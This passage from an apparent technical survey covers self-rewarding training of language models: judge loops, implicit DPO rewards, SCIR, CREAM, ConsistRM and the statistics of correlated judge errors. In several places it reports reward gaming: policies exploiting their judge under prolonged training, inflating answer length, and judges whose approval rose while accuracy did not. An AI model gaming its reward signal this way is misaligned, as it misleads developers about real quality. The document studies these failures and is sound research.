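5. DPO on these pairs produced the next model.

The second round used 3,964 pairs and the third used 6,942. The win rate in the table is the share of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's.

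| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Answer length relative to round 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The win rate doubled, but the answers more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers tend to receive better ratings. They themselves also compared answers to 50 instructions, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and saw the same upward trend. This small comparison does not separate quality from length either.

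Training on human-provided grading examples raised the judge's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training added only three points. The model's answers also improved unevenly across tasks. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17, while the score for writing, humanities and similar tasks rose from 8.55 to 9.10. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They also found that training on preference pairs helped, whereas adding only the high-scoring answers to the training data did not.

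### Training the judge as well

The pairs in this loop teach the model to answer, and nothing in them directly teaches it to judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* adds a third role for the same model, a meta-judge that evaluates its judgements. In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judges every answer 11 times, which makes about 385,000 written judgements. The average scores produce preference pairs of answers, as before. To produce preference pairs of judgements, the loop takes these steps:

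1. For each prompt, it selects the answer whose 11 scores varied most.
2. It shows the meta-judge two judgements of that answer at a time, in both orders, and asks which applies the rubric more accurately.
3. It gives less weight to wins from the position that wins more often. If the judgement shown first wins 70% of the time, a win from first place counts 0.3 and a win from second place counts 0.7.
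4. It fits an Elo rating to each judgement from these weighted wins, much as chess federations rate players.
5. It pairs the highest-rated judgement with the lowest-rated one for DPO, and drops the pair if the preferred judgement is too long.

The loop also controls length when it pairs answers. The preferred answer is the shortest one scoring within a set tolerance of the highest score, and the rejected answer is the longest one within the same tolerance of the lowest. For example, if scores run from 2.5 to 4.5 and the tolerance is 10% of that range, the preferred answer is the shortest with a score of at least 4.3, and the rejected answer is the longest with a score of at most 2.7.

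The next table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Both loops start from the same model, already trained on Yuan and colleagues' grading examples.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding with length control | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| The same with a meta-judge | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Answers stayed about the same length throughout, so these gains are more convincing than those of the original loop. But the loop without the meta-judge gained ten of the 14 points, and after three rounds the two loops were less than one point apart. Most of the evidence for the meta-judge comes from the fourth round, when the loop was no longer training on judgements.

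Later work tried to improve the judge in other ways. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual reasoning steps to address the weak results in mathematics. Self-Taught Evaluators builds its own training data for the judge. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), it constructs a better and a worse answer to each instruction and keeps the judge's reasoning only when it reaches the intended verdict. The same survey notes that many such loops still use human-written prompts, a human-designed judging format, or initial supervised training.

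Judge rewards also work in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found that training on rewards from written judgements gave similar results to training on labels in tasks with checkable answers. Results depended much more on the choice of policy than on the choice of judge, and a policy that judged itself during training did about as well as one with a separate judge. With prolonged training, however, the policy learned to exploit the judge.

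*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) includes random rewards as a control. After 100 GRPO steps, the model scored 72.8% on MATH500 with random rewards and 75.5% with rewards from a judge built on the same underlying model. It scored 76.8% with a calibrated judge, whose confidence better matches how often it is right, and 76.9% with an answer key. The calibrated judge's four-point lead over random rewards is solid, but its lead over the ordinary judge could be chance, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1 points. On the harder AIME 2025, the model scored 13.1% with the answer key and 10.8% with the calibrated judge.

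### Deriving the implicit reward

The implicit reward comes from the drift-penalised objective of RLHF, whose best policy $\pi_r$ is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Rewriting the objective for one prompt shows why:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_r\big]$$

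Here $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which does not depend on the policy $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi_r$.

If training has brought a model to this optimum, its implicit reward $s_\theta(y)$, the log-ratio from the DPO loss, equals the true reward minus $\beta\log Z(x)$. Both answers in a pair share that unknown term, so subtracting one reward from the other removes it. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

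$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_1) - s_\theta(y_2)\big)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. The first answer's log-probability is −50 under the reference model and −42 under the trained one. For the second answer, the values are −33 and −30. The gains are 8 and 3, so the implicit rewards are 0.8 and 0.3, and the preference for the first answer is $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%. The second answer is still far more probable under the trained model, so a reward based on whole-answer probability would be higher for the second answer.

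Because $Z(x)$ differs between prompts, an answer that scores 0.8 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 0.3 on another. Every answer also scores zero if the policy and the reference model are identical, so a developer needs a model that has already learned some preferences and an older copy to compare it with.

Zhou and colleagues test a self-rewarding loop in which this implicit reward labels new pairs of answers and DPO trains on the labels. In the example, the label would mark the first answer as better without recording that the preference was only 62%, so the next round would strengthen a weak preference. On pairs the model has already trained on, the implicit reward mostly returns the old labels. The loop can therefore help only if those old preferences carry over correctly to new answers. The model's own judge reward is a weak check on the labels, since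 Zhou and colleagues found that the two scores disagreed on about half of all pairs in a standard self-rewarding loop.

### Reading a reward from an ordinary model's token scores

Some researchers skip the preference training and take the reward from the probabilities of an ordinary model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current policy, $\pi_t$. With $\pi_t$ also serving as the reference model, the formula for the best policy gives

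$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 1 and a prompt has two possible answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, one round moves them to 0.69 and 0.31. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it moves them to 0.99 and 0.01. This shift towards outputs that were already more likely is called sharpening. It helps only if the more likely answer was the better one.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that the likelier answer often is better, because any model that has learned to predict the next token already contains a reward. They draw on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the behaviour of an expert. One form of it maximises the same quantity as next-token prediction, so the raw token scores that a language model computes, called logits, already solve the problem. Each token then earns the reward

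$$\hat r(s_h,a_h) = \alpha\log\pi(a_h \mid s_h) + V(s_h) - V(s_{h+1})$$

where $s_h$ is the text so far, $a_h$ is the next token, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $V$ is an estimate, computed from the logits, of the reward still to come. Over a whole answer, each $V$ cancels against the next, which leaves

$$\hat r(x,y) = \alpha\log\pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, as $Z(x)$ does. This leaves the log-probability of the whole answer, the same certainty reward that led to very short answers in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

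Even so, this reward ranked answers well. Li and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs for evaluating reward models, and it chose the better answer 70.2% of the time. The best judge prompt on the same model scored 64.6%, and the best of four trained reward models scored 70.1%. On the hardest comparisons, the reward scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, while the probability of "Yes" scored 57.8%. A developer can also steer the reward with instructions. When they described one of four professional domains in the prompt, each version did best on the preferences of its own domain.

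The training results are weaker. With a frozen copy of itself as the reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 63.0% to 67.4% on MATH-500 and from 33.0% to 38.8% on average over five benchmarks. TTRL, which uses majority voting as the reward, raised the same model to 83.4% on MATH-500, but it trained on the test questions. In one example from Li and colleagues, the untrained model drifts into nonsense and stray Python code, while the trained model gives a short, clear solution. A reward that favours short answers would correct that fault, so part of the gain may have little to do with better reasoning.

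Li and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the trained policy's error that grows in proportion to answer length, whereas the bound for the original model grows with the square of that length. A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error. The proof also assumes that the people who wrote the training text were close to optimal under the true reward, which is plausible for carefully chosen demonstrations but much less so for web text. Li and colleagues argue that a second round of training adds nothing, because the new policy is already optimal for its own reward. They warn that the method could amplify a base model's biases and factual errors.

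Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, try to avoid this problem by scoring answers with a different model. The reward is the average log-probability that the second model gives to each token of the answer, so it is not strictly internal. Across four model families, the trained models won 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons with their untrained versions on open-ended instructions.

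### Where the implicit reward generalises badly

Razin and colleagues compared three kinds of reward model, trained from the same language models on the same labelled preferences. One used the implicit reward, one used the probability of "Yes", and one added a small scoring layer, as standard reward models do. The training set had 2,000 pairs of chat answers, and the six language models had 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each kind ranked a pair correctly.

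| Test answers | Implicit reward | "Yes" judge | Scoring layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, as in training | 64.6% | 71.4% | 75.2% |
| Chat, paraphrased | 57.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| Chat, in French | 61.6% | 66.0% | 64.5% |
| Chat, in Spanish | 61.2% | 67.2% | 66.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 73.7% | 49.7% | 51.3% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.3% | 56.5% | 59.4% |
| Code (RewardBench) | 83.0% | 78.6% | 75.4% |

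The implicit reward did worst when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. To isolate the problem in a smaller experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer agreement with a statement, using answers such as "A truthful reply is yes" and "My judgement: no". The implicit reward ranked the training answers perfectly but was right on only about 2% of paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" versus "I lean toward nope". The other two kinds of reward model ranked every paraphrase correctly.

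This happens because a language model's last layer has a separate set of weights for each token. If the rest of the network is frozen and each answer is one token long, training the model to prefer "yes" to "no" changes only the weights for those two tokens, so the comparison between "certainly" and "nope" stays at 50%. Longer answers can make this worse, because raising the probability of "yes" at one point in a text lowers the probability of other words that would fit there, including "certainly". A "Yes" judge avoids this problem because its verdict always uses the same two tokens. To tell good answers from bad, it has to rely on the network's internal representation of the answer, which captures much of the meaning.

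Li and colleagues point out that the "Yes" judge is mathematically a special case of their reward that applies the token score to a verdict instead of an answer. Experiments by Razin and colleagues suggest that the choice between scoring a verdict and scoring an answer matters a great deal once preference training begins.

A model's implicit reward can identify correct answers that the model cannot generate. Razin and colleagues trained a model to recognise routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, yet the model failed to generate a single valid route. This can happen because the reward depends on the relative change in an answer's probability, so a correct answer can earn a high reward while remaining extremely unlikely. The result is evidence against a rival explanation for the implicit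 reward's weakness, which is that the model must learn to write good answers and this is harder than recognising them.

The best evidence against the criticism is that, in the same data, the implicit reward beat both alternatives on one mathematics set and on code after training on chat. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work. The advantage was not general. When they trained on mathematics instead, the implicit reward fell to 51.5% on a differently worded set of mathematics answers, while the "Yes" judge reached 91.8%. The RM-Bench result of Li and colleagues is weaker evidence because they did no preference training and so did not test this failure. In *AgentRM* (2025), an explicit reward model did better than an implicit one and a prompted judge on tasks for AI agents.

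### When to use which score

A judge reward is the better choice for the first round of training, when the model has no learned preferences from which to compute an implicit reward. It also suits goals that a developer can state in words, because the developer can change the reward by editing the rubric, without retraining. It is safer when answers vary in wording or language. However, the model must be able to judge the task well, and a few hundred human-ranked answers are enough to check this before training.

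The implicit reward takes less computation than using the model as judge. Scoring seven answers takes 14 passes, one through the policy and one through the reference model for each answer. Comparing every pair with four judge prompts takes 84 passes, and scoring each answer 11 times takes 77 written judgements. The implicit reward also has no position bias, because it scores each answer separately. It makes most sense in later rounds, when new answers resemble those in the earlier preference data, or for a subject on which the judge has done little better than guessing in a test.

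Token scores from an ordinary model require no rubric or preference training. They are a reasonable way to rank answers of similar length, but optimising them as a reward is risky because a policy can raise its score by writing shorter answers.

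## Training two internal rewards to agree

After preference training, a developer can rank a pair of answers by either the judge reward or the implicit reward. If both rewards measured quality well, they would usually rank the same answer higher. Zhou and colleagues tested this in the standard self-rewarding loop with Mistral-7B-v0.3. Over three rounds, the two rewards disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from random rankings.

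The judge's score may have been little better than chance. The judge was right only about 50% of the time on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with reference labels. If one score is right half the time and its errors are unrelated to the other's, the two disagree on half of all pairs, however accurate the other is. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the labels from earlier rounds were inaccurate, and that the judge improved little because nothing in the loop trained it directly. Both explanations are consistent with a judge whose choices are close to random. Even on pairs from the previous round's training, the two scores disagreed 48% to 50% of the time. The implicit reward mostly reproduces the previous judge's labels on those pairs, so the current judge disagreed with the previous one about half the time.

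Their remedy, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), trains the two scores to agree and runs DPO only on pairs where they do.

### How SCIR works

Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 6,000 demonstrations and 2,000 examples of judging. They made the judging examples from 500 preference pairs in a public dataset, writing each pair into four judge prompts, so outside labels enter here. Each of the three rounds then runs as follows:

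1. The current model writes four answers to each of 4,000 prompts, and a program picks two of the four at random. Nobody marks a winner.
2. At each training step, the model scores the pair in both ways. $P$ is the probability that the first answer is better according to the implicit reward, and $Q$ is the same probability according to the judge, averaged over the four prompts.
3. A consistency loss pushes the two scores towards confident agreement.
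4. If both scores favour the same answer, DPO trains on the pair with that answer as the winner. Otherwise the pair adds nothing to the DPO loss.

In SCIR, labels change as the model trains, whereas the standard loop keeps them fixed for a whole round. A pair that DPO skips on the first pass can therefore be used on the second. The reference model for $P$ is the original Mistral-7B, so $P$ reflects all the training since then. In the first round, that training consists only of imitation, so $P$ initially measures which answer the demonstrations made more probable.

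The consistency loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = c_P\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\bar P) + H(Q)\big] + c_Q\big[\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\bar Q) + H(P)\big]$$

The first bracket trains the judge to match the implicit reward, and the second trains the implicit reward to match the judge. A bar marks a score used as a fixed target, so no gradient flows through it. The switch $c_P$ is 1 if $P$ gives either answer a probability above 0.7 and 0 otherwise, and $c_Q$ does the same for $Q$, so a low-confidence score never serves as a target. The KL terms favour agreement, and the entropy terms, written $H$, favour certainty.

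With the KL terms alone, the model could minimise the loss by scoring every pair 0.5. The entropy terms penalise that solution, and the threshold stops an uncertain score from pulling a confident one towards 0.5. If neither score passes 0.7, the consistency loss for that pair is zero.

Adding the entropy has a further effect, which becomes visible when the two terms in a bracket are written as one:

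$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\bar P) + H(Q) = -\,Q\log \bar P - (1-Q)\log(1-\bar P)$$

This loss is linear in $Q$, so for any target above 0.5 it keeps falling until $Q$ reaches 1. A target of 0.73 therefore pushes the judge past the point where the two scores match and towards certainty.

### One pair, step by step

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the first answer by 6 and lowered that of the second by 4, relative to the original model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.6 and −0.4, so $P = \sigma(1.0) = 0.73$. The judge gives the first answer a probability of 0.55. Only the implicit reward passes the threshold, so it is the target and training moves the judge toward it. The table shows the loss for several values of $Q$.

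| Judge's probability $Q$ | KL term | Entropy term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.175 | 0.688 | 0.863 |
| 0.55 | 0.075 | 0.688 | 0.763 |
| 0.73 | 0.000 | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| 0.95 | 0.165 | 0.199 | 0.363 |

Both scores favour the first answer, so DPO also trains on the pair. The DPO loss starts each round at $\log 2$, or 0.693, because its reference is the model from the start of the round. Later in the round, SCIR uses either that model or the original one as the reference, whichever sets the harder target. Adding the consistency loss, which has a weight of 1, brings the pair's total loss to 1.456.

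Now suppose the judge's score had been 0.45. The two scores would disagree and DPO would skip the pair, but the consistency loss would still pull the judge towards the first answer. Once $Q$ passed 0.5, the pair would count as agreed and enter preference training. This would happen without any new information about the two answers, only because the loss had moved the less confident score towards the more confident one.

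### Results and ablation

The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, average answer length, and MT-Bench scores. The external reward model, Skywork-Reward, was trained on preference data outside the loop.

| Source of the preference labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Answer length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reward | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% | 965 → 1,192 | 5.7 → 5.6 |
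| Implicit reward | 10.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% | 14.2% | 952 → 1,390 | 5.6 → 5.9 |
| External reward model | 10.2% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 945 → 1,291 | 5.4 → 5.8 |
| SCIR | 10.8% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 24.9% | 953 → 1,941 | 5.4 → 6.2 |

SCIR, which labels its own data, beat the external reward model by nine points. This does not show that SCIR's labels were better, because the training methods also differed. The external reward model supplied fixed labels for ordinary DPO, while SCIR used changing labels, a length penalty and a special choice of reference model. Zhou and colleagues add that the external model may have been less reliable on answers unlike those in its training data.

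The AlpacaEval score may also overstate the improvement. Answers doubled in length, and the metric's length adjustment may not fully remove the advantage this gives. One of SCIR's two judge prompts is also AlpacaEval's evaluation prompt, so training rewarded the model for answers that did well under the benchmark's own instructions. The improvement on MT-Bench is smaller and comes mainly from the second turn of each conversation, where the score rose from 4.4 to 5.6.

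Scores on knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed, with MMLU going from 60.0% to 59.7% and GSM8K from 36.6% to 36.5%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a low learning rate and to training prompts that had little to do with those tests. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, a stronger starting model, SCIR raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.1% to 34.8% in two rounds, and a third round raised it only to 35.0%. The judge-only loop finished at 24.0%, with much longer answers.

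Zhou and colleagues tested which parts of SCIR mattered by repeating the last round with one part removed. They started from the second-round Mistral-7B model, which had a win rate of 18.5%.

| Version of the third round | Length-controlled win rate | Gain over round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full SCIR | 24.9% | 6.4 points |
| No consistency loss | 22.7% | 4.2 points |
| No preference optimisation on agreed pairs | 22.4% | 3.9 points |
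| One judge prompt | 23.8% | 5.4 points |
| No length penalty | 23.4% | 5.0 points |
| Ordinary reference model | 23.6% | 5.1 points |

Training on pairs where the two rewards agreed produced about two thirds of the round's gain without the consistency loss. Adding that loss raised the win rate by another 2.2 points, but this figure is uncertain because the table reports only one result per version, and a win rate near 25% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

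On the other hand, the ablation may understate the effect of the consistency loss. Every version started from a model that had already been through two rounds of consistency training, so the scores already agreed much more often than in the standard loop. A run without the loss from the first round onwards would settle this, but the paper does not include one. The two main parts also overlap. When the judge is confident, the second bracket of the consistency loss moves the implicit reward towards the judge's choice, which is a form of preference training. This explains how the model could improve by 3.9 points without a DPO term.

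### Comparing rankings across rounds

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) measures agreement between rounds of training instead of between kinds of score. It is designed for models of about 7 billion parameters, which are often too weak to judge well from a prompt, so it uses only the implicit reward. In each round, the model writes five answers to every prompt, and a program ranks them twice, once with the current model's implicit reward and once with the previous round's. The program then computes the share of answer pairs that both rankings put in the same order. The paper expresses this share as $(\tau+1)/2$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's $\tau$, a standard measure of rank agreement. If one ranking is A, B, C, D, E and the other is A, C, B, E, D, they order eight of the ten pairs alike, so the share is 0.8.

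The average share over all prompts, $C$, determines how firmly the model learns its own labels. The current model's top answer $y^+$ and bottom answer $y^-$ form a pair, and the loss includes that pair in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^+, y^-) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^-, y^+)$$

If $C$ is 0.8, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards give $y^+$ an 80% chance of being better. Ordinary DPO has no such minimum, so it keeps widening the gap between the answers. CREAM softens labels, while SCIR filters them. Because CREAM uses one value of $C$ for the whole dataset, it treats pairs on which the two rankings disagree the same as pairs on which they agree.

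Wang and colleagues averaged accuracy over five sets of science, common-sense and mathematics questions. The external reward in the table also used the benchmarks' training labels.

| Model | Before preference training | Plain self-rewarding | CREAM, $C$ set by hand | CREAM | External reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, two rounds | 80.2% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 83.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama-2, two rounds | 49.4% | 40.1% | 50.0% | 50.5% | 59.4% |

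CREAM mainly prevents the losses that plain self-rewarding causes. Plain self-rewarding lowered Llama-2's score by nine points, while CREAM raised it by one. After five rounds, Llama-3 had fallen to 68.6% with plain self-rewarding but scored 82.7% with CREAM. Measuring $C$ instead of picking its value by hand added two points on Llama-3 but only half a point on Llama-2, where almost any softening of the labels would have avoided the losses.

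The values of $C$ complicate the explanation that consistent rankings give better labels. In the first round of preference training on Llama-3, $C$ averaged 0.39. A value below 0.5 gives more weight to the reversed pair, which pushes the model towards the answer it ranked last. Wang and colleagues consider the value acceptable, and accuracy rose by 1.5 points in that round, but better labels can hardly explain the rise. The low value may be an artefact of the comparison used in the first round. Because there is no earlier round to draw on, the method compares the implicit reward with the initial model's raw log-probabilities, which measure something else.

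In the second round, $C$ jumped to 0.92. Wang and colleagues note that consecutive models tend to behave alike because each one trains on labels from the one before. A high $C$ may therefore show only that the training worked. Using an external reward model instead of the previous model as the second ranker raised Llama-2's average after one round from 48.8% to 50.2%, but made no real difference to Llama-3.

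### Training a judge on its own verdicts

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement to train a judge, without involving the answering model. The judge reads a question with two answers, writes a critique and picks the better answer. For each pair, the method samples eight judgements, scoring each as +1 if it favours the second answer and −1 if it favours the first. It averages the eight scores, adds the average of all earlier pseudo-labels for the same pair, and takes the sign of the sum as the new pseudo-label.

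A first label is very hard to reverse. Suppose the earlier label was +1 and only three of the eight new verdicts favour the second answer. Their average is −0.25, and adding it to the earlier label gives +0.75, so the label stays at +1 even though five of the eight verdicts oppose it. Even eight opposing verdicts would only bring the sum to zero, and the pair would then earn no reward on that pass.

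GRPO then trains the judge with a reward of +1 for each verdict that matches the pseudo-label and −1 for each that does not. A matching verdict receives another 0.1 if its critique is among those most similar to the others in the group, measured by comparing the vectors that a separate embedding model produces for the critiques.

| Training of Qwen3-8B as a judge | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
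|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Majority vote, as in TTRL | 71.7% |
| Human labels | 72.5% |
| ConsistRM | 73.5% |
| ConsistRM without the critique bonus | 72.2% |
| ConsistRM without the current vote | 72.3% |
| ConsistRM without earlier labels | 70.4% |

Memory of earlier labels matters most. Removing it left the judge slightly worse than before training. If the current vote is removed instead, the formula repeats each pair's first label for the rest of the run, but the judge still did nearly as well as one trained on human labels. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the labels fixed while the judge changes.

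The procedure used some golden labels. Liang and colleagues started from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, and used its labels to remove every pair that the untrained judge got right in all eight attempts. Those pairs would have taught the judge little under GRPO. On the remaining pairs, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose from 80% to 91.5% during training. Removing the wrong pseudo-labels and training again changed the final average only from 73.5% to 73.3%, so errors at that rate did little harm.

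### When agreement is evidence

SCIR, CREAM and ConsistRM all treat agreement as a sign that a label is correct. Probability theory supports this when the judges' errors are independent. If two such judges are each right on 70% of pairs, both are right on 49% and both are wrong on 9%, so they agree on 58%. When they agree, they are right 84% of the time (49/58). Keeping only the agreed pairs discards 42% of the data and cuts the error rate from 30% to about 16%. On RewardBench, Zhou and colleagues found that the judge and implicit rewards were more accurate on the pairs they agreed on than either was overall.

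If the second judge copies the first, they agree on every pair but are still right on only 70%, so their agreement doesn't make a judgment more likely to be right. In general, how much agreement helps depends on the correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones.

| Correlation between errors | Pairs on which the judges agree | Accuracy on those pairs |
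|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 84% |
| 0.21 | 67% | 80% |
| 0.56 | 82% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% |

As the correlation rises, the judges agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A developer who sees only the agreement rate would mistake the last row for the best.

The two middle values come from real judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges, made from five open models with two prompt formats each, and found an average error correlation of 0.21. It estimated that the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*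 (2025) had already found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors correlate even with those of a different type of judge.

The evidence is mixed on whether two scores from one model share more errors than scores from separate models do. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the two prompt formats of a single model shared slightly fewer errors than different models did on RewardBench, but considerably more on another dataset. The two scores that SCIR starts with disagree on half of all pairs, which also suggests that their errors don't overlap heavily, since two scores with the same errors would never disagree. But independent errors are useful only if both scores are informative. For example, a judge that is right 70% of the time is still right 70% of the time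 when it agrees with a judge that guesses.

In CREAM's second round, consecutive models ranked 92% of answer pairs in the same order. Two independent rankers would each need to be about 96% accurate to agree that often. Wang and colleagues put the models' ranking accuracy at no more than 70%, so most of the agreement must have come from what the two models had in common, including their mistakes.

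### What training for agreement does to the evidence

A filter that keeps agreed pairs relies on whatever independence the scores have, and training with the consistency loss removes that independence. On 100 pairs, the two independent judges from before agree on 58, of which 49 have the right label, and disagree on the other 42. Training them to agree settles those 42 in favour of the more confident judge. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, 21 of them are settled correctly. The judges now agree on all 100 pairs, but only 70 of the labels are right, so the accuracy of an agreed label has fallen from 84% to 70%.

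The outcome is better if the more confident judge is usually right. If it is right in two thirds of the disputes, 28 of them end with the correct label, and 77 of the 100 labels are right. Sharing information has then raised each judge's accuracy from 70% to 77%, but an agreed label is still less reliable than it was before training. The case for the consistency loss therefore depends on how well confidence predicts accuracy on disputed pairs, and the loss makes it a worse predictor by pushing scores towards certainty.

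One of SCIR's results counts against this worry. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, accuracy on the RewardBench pairs where the two scores agreed rose from round to round under SCIR and fell in the loop without consistency training. RewardBench has golden labels, so agreement alone could not have raised the accuracy. The result suggests that each score gave the other a useful training signal, at least over three rounds. However, Zhou and colleagues left out pairs for which a method gave no valid preference, so the compared accuracies come from different subsets.

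If the judge changes along with the policy, early mistakes can multiply over later rounds. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured this with Llama-3.1-8B on safety questions. They corrupted some of the model's own labels until 72% matched GPT-5's verdicts. After the same first update, one run let the judge change with the policy and a control run used a frozen judge. By the third round, answer quality had fallen by a further 12.8 points with the changing judge and 0.1 points with the frozen one. The experiment did not include SCIR, but SCIR ties the two scores together even more tightly because each is a training target for the other.

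Adding judges from other model families does not guarantee a solution. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Chenyu Zhou, 2026) trained Qwen3 models against their own verdicts on GSM8K, with the models' reasoning suppressed. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while answer accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict ensemble of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the resulting errors. Errors that judges share can pass through a consensus filter into preference data. When Hossain and colleagues used DPO to train small models on filtered data containing such errors, the models separated good answers from bad ones less clearly, although their accuracy did not change measurably.

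For a developer, the agreed-pairs rule is the safer half of SCIR. It kept about two thirds of the last round's gain in the ablation, and it lets the scores disagree. Freezing the judge for several rounds further protects its independence, but the judge cannot improve during that time. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* takes the opposite approach to SCIR. It attributes the failure of self-rewarding partly to rewards that are too closely tied to the model's own predictions, and it uses an ensemble of models and their disagreements to select training examples.

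Whichever design a developer chooses, a sample of labelled pairs can show whether agreement still means anything. If the two scores have accuracies $a$ and $b$ and independent errors, their agreed labels should be right with probability

$$\frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

A measured accuracy well below this value means the scores share errors. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to choose among voting rules, but an estimate from so few pairs is rough. It also needs repeating after each round because training changes both scores. More independence does not always make up for lower accuracy. On RewardBench, adding five weaker open models to six leading ones doubled the independent evidence and gave a majority vote that was right 91.5% of the time, but three of the leading models on their own reached 93.3%.

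## Labelling a whole dataset so that the labels support one another

SCIR, CREAM and ConsistRM look for agreement among scores for the same answers, while internal coherence maximization (ICM), a method by Wen and colleagues, looks for agreement among labels across a whole dataset. Each item is a statement to mark True or False, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B". A developer could also use moral claims. ICM searches for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from all the others. The developer then fine-tunes a classifier or a reward model on those labels, or puts them into a prompt as examples.

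### Contrast-consistent search

ICM's best-known ancestor is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced. CCS ignores what the model would answer and reads its hidden states, the numbers the network computes while processing a text. For each yes–no question, a program writes out both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the hidden state for each. It subtracts the average "Yes" state from the first and the average "No" state from the second, so that the last word alone does not separate them. A small probe, a linear function followed by $\sigma$, then turns the two states into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that each text is true. Training the probe minimises

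$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term penalises outputs near 0.5. That probe has a loss of 0.25 per question, while one that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten datasets. Prompting the same models, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues tried to mislead a model called UnifiedQA by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one, the model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS applied to its hidden states stayed above 80%.

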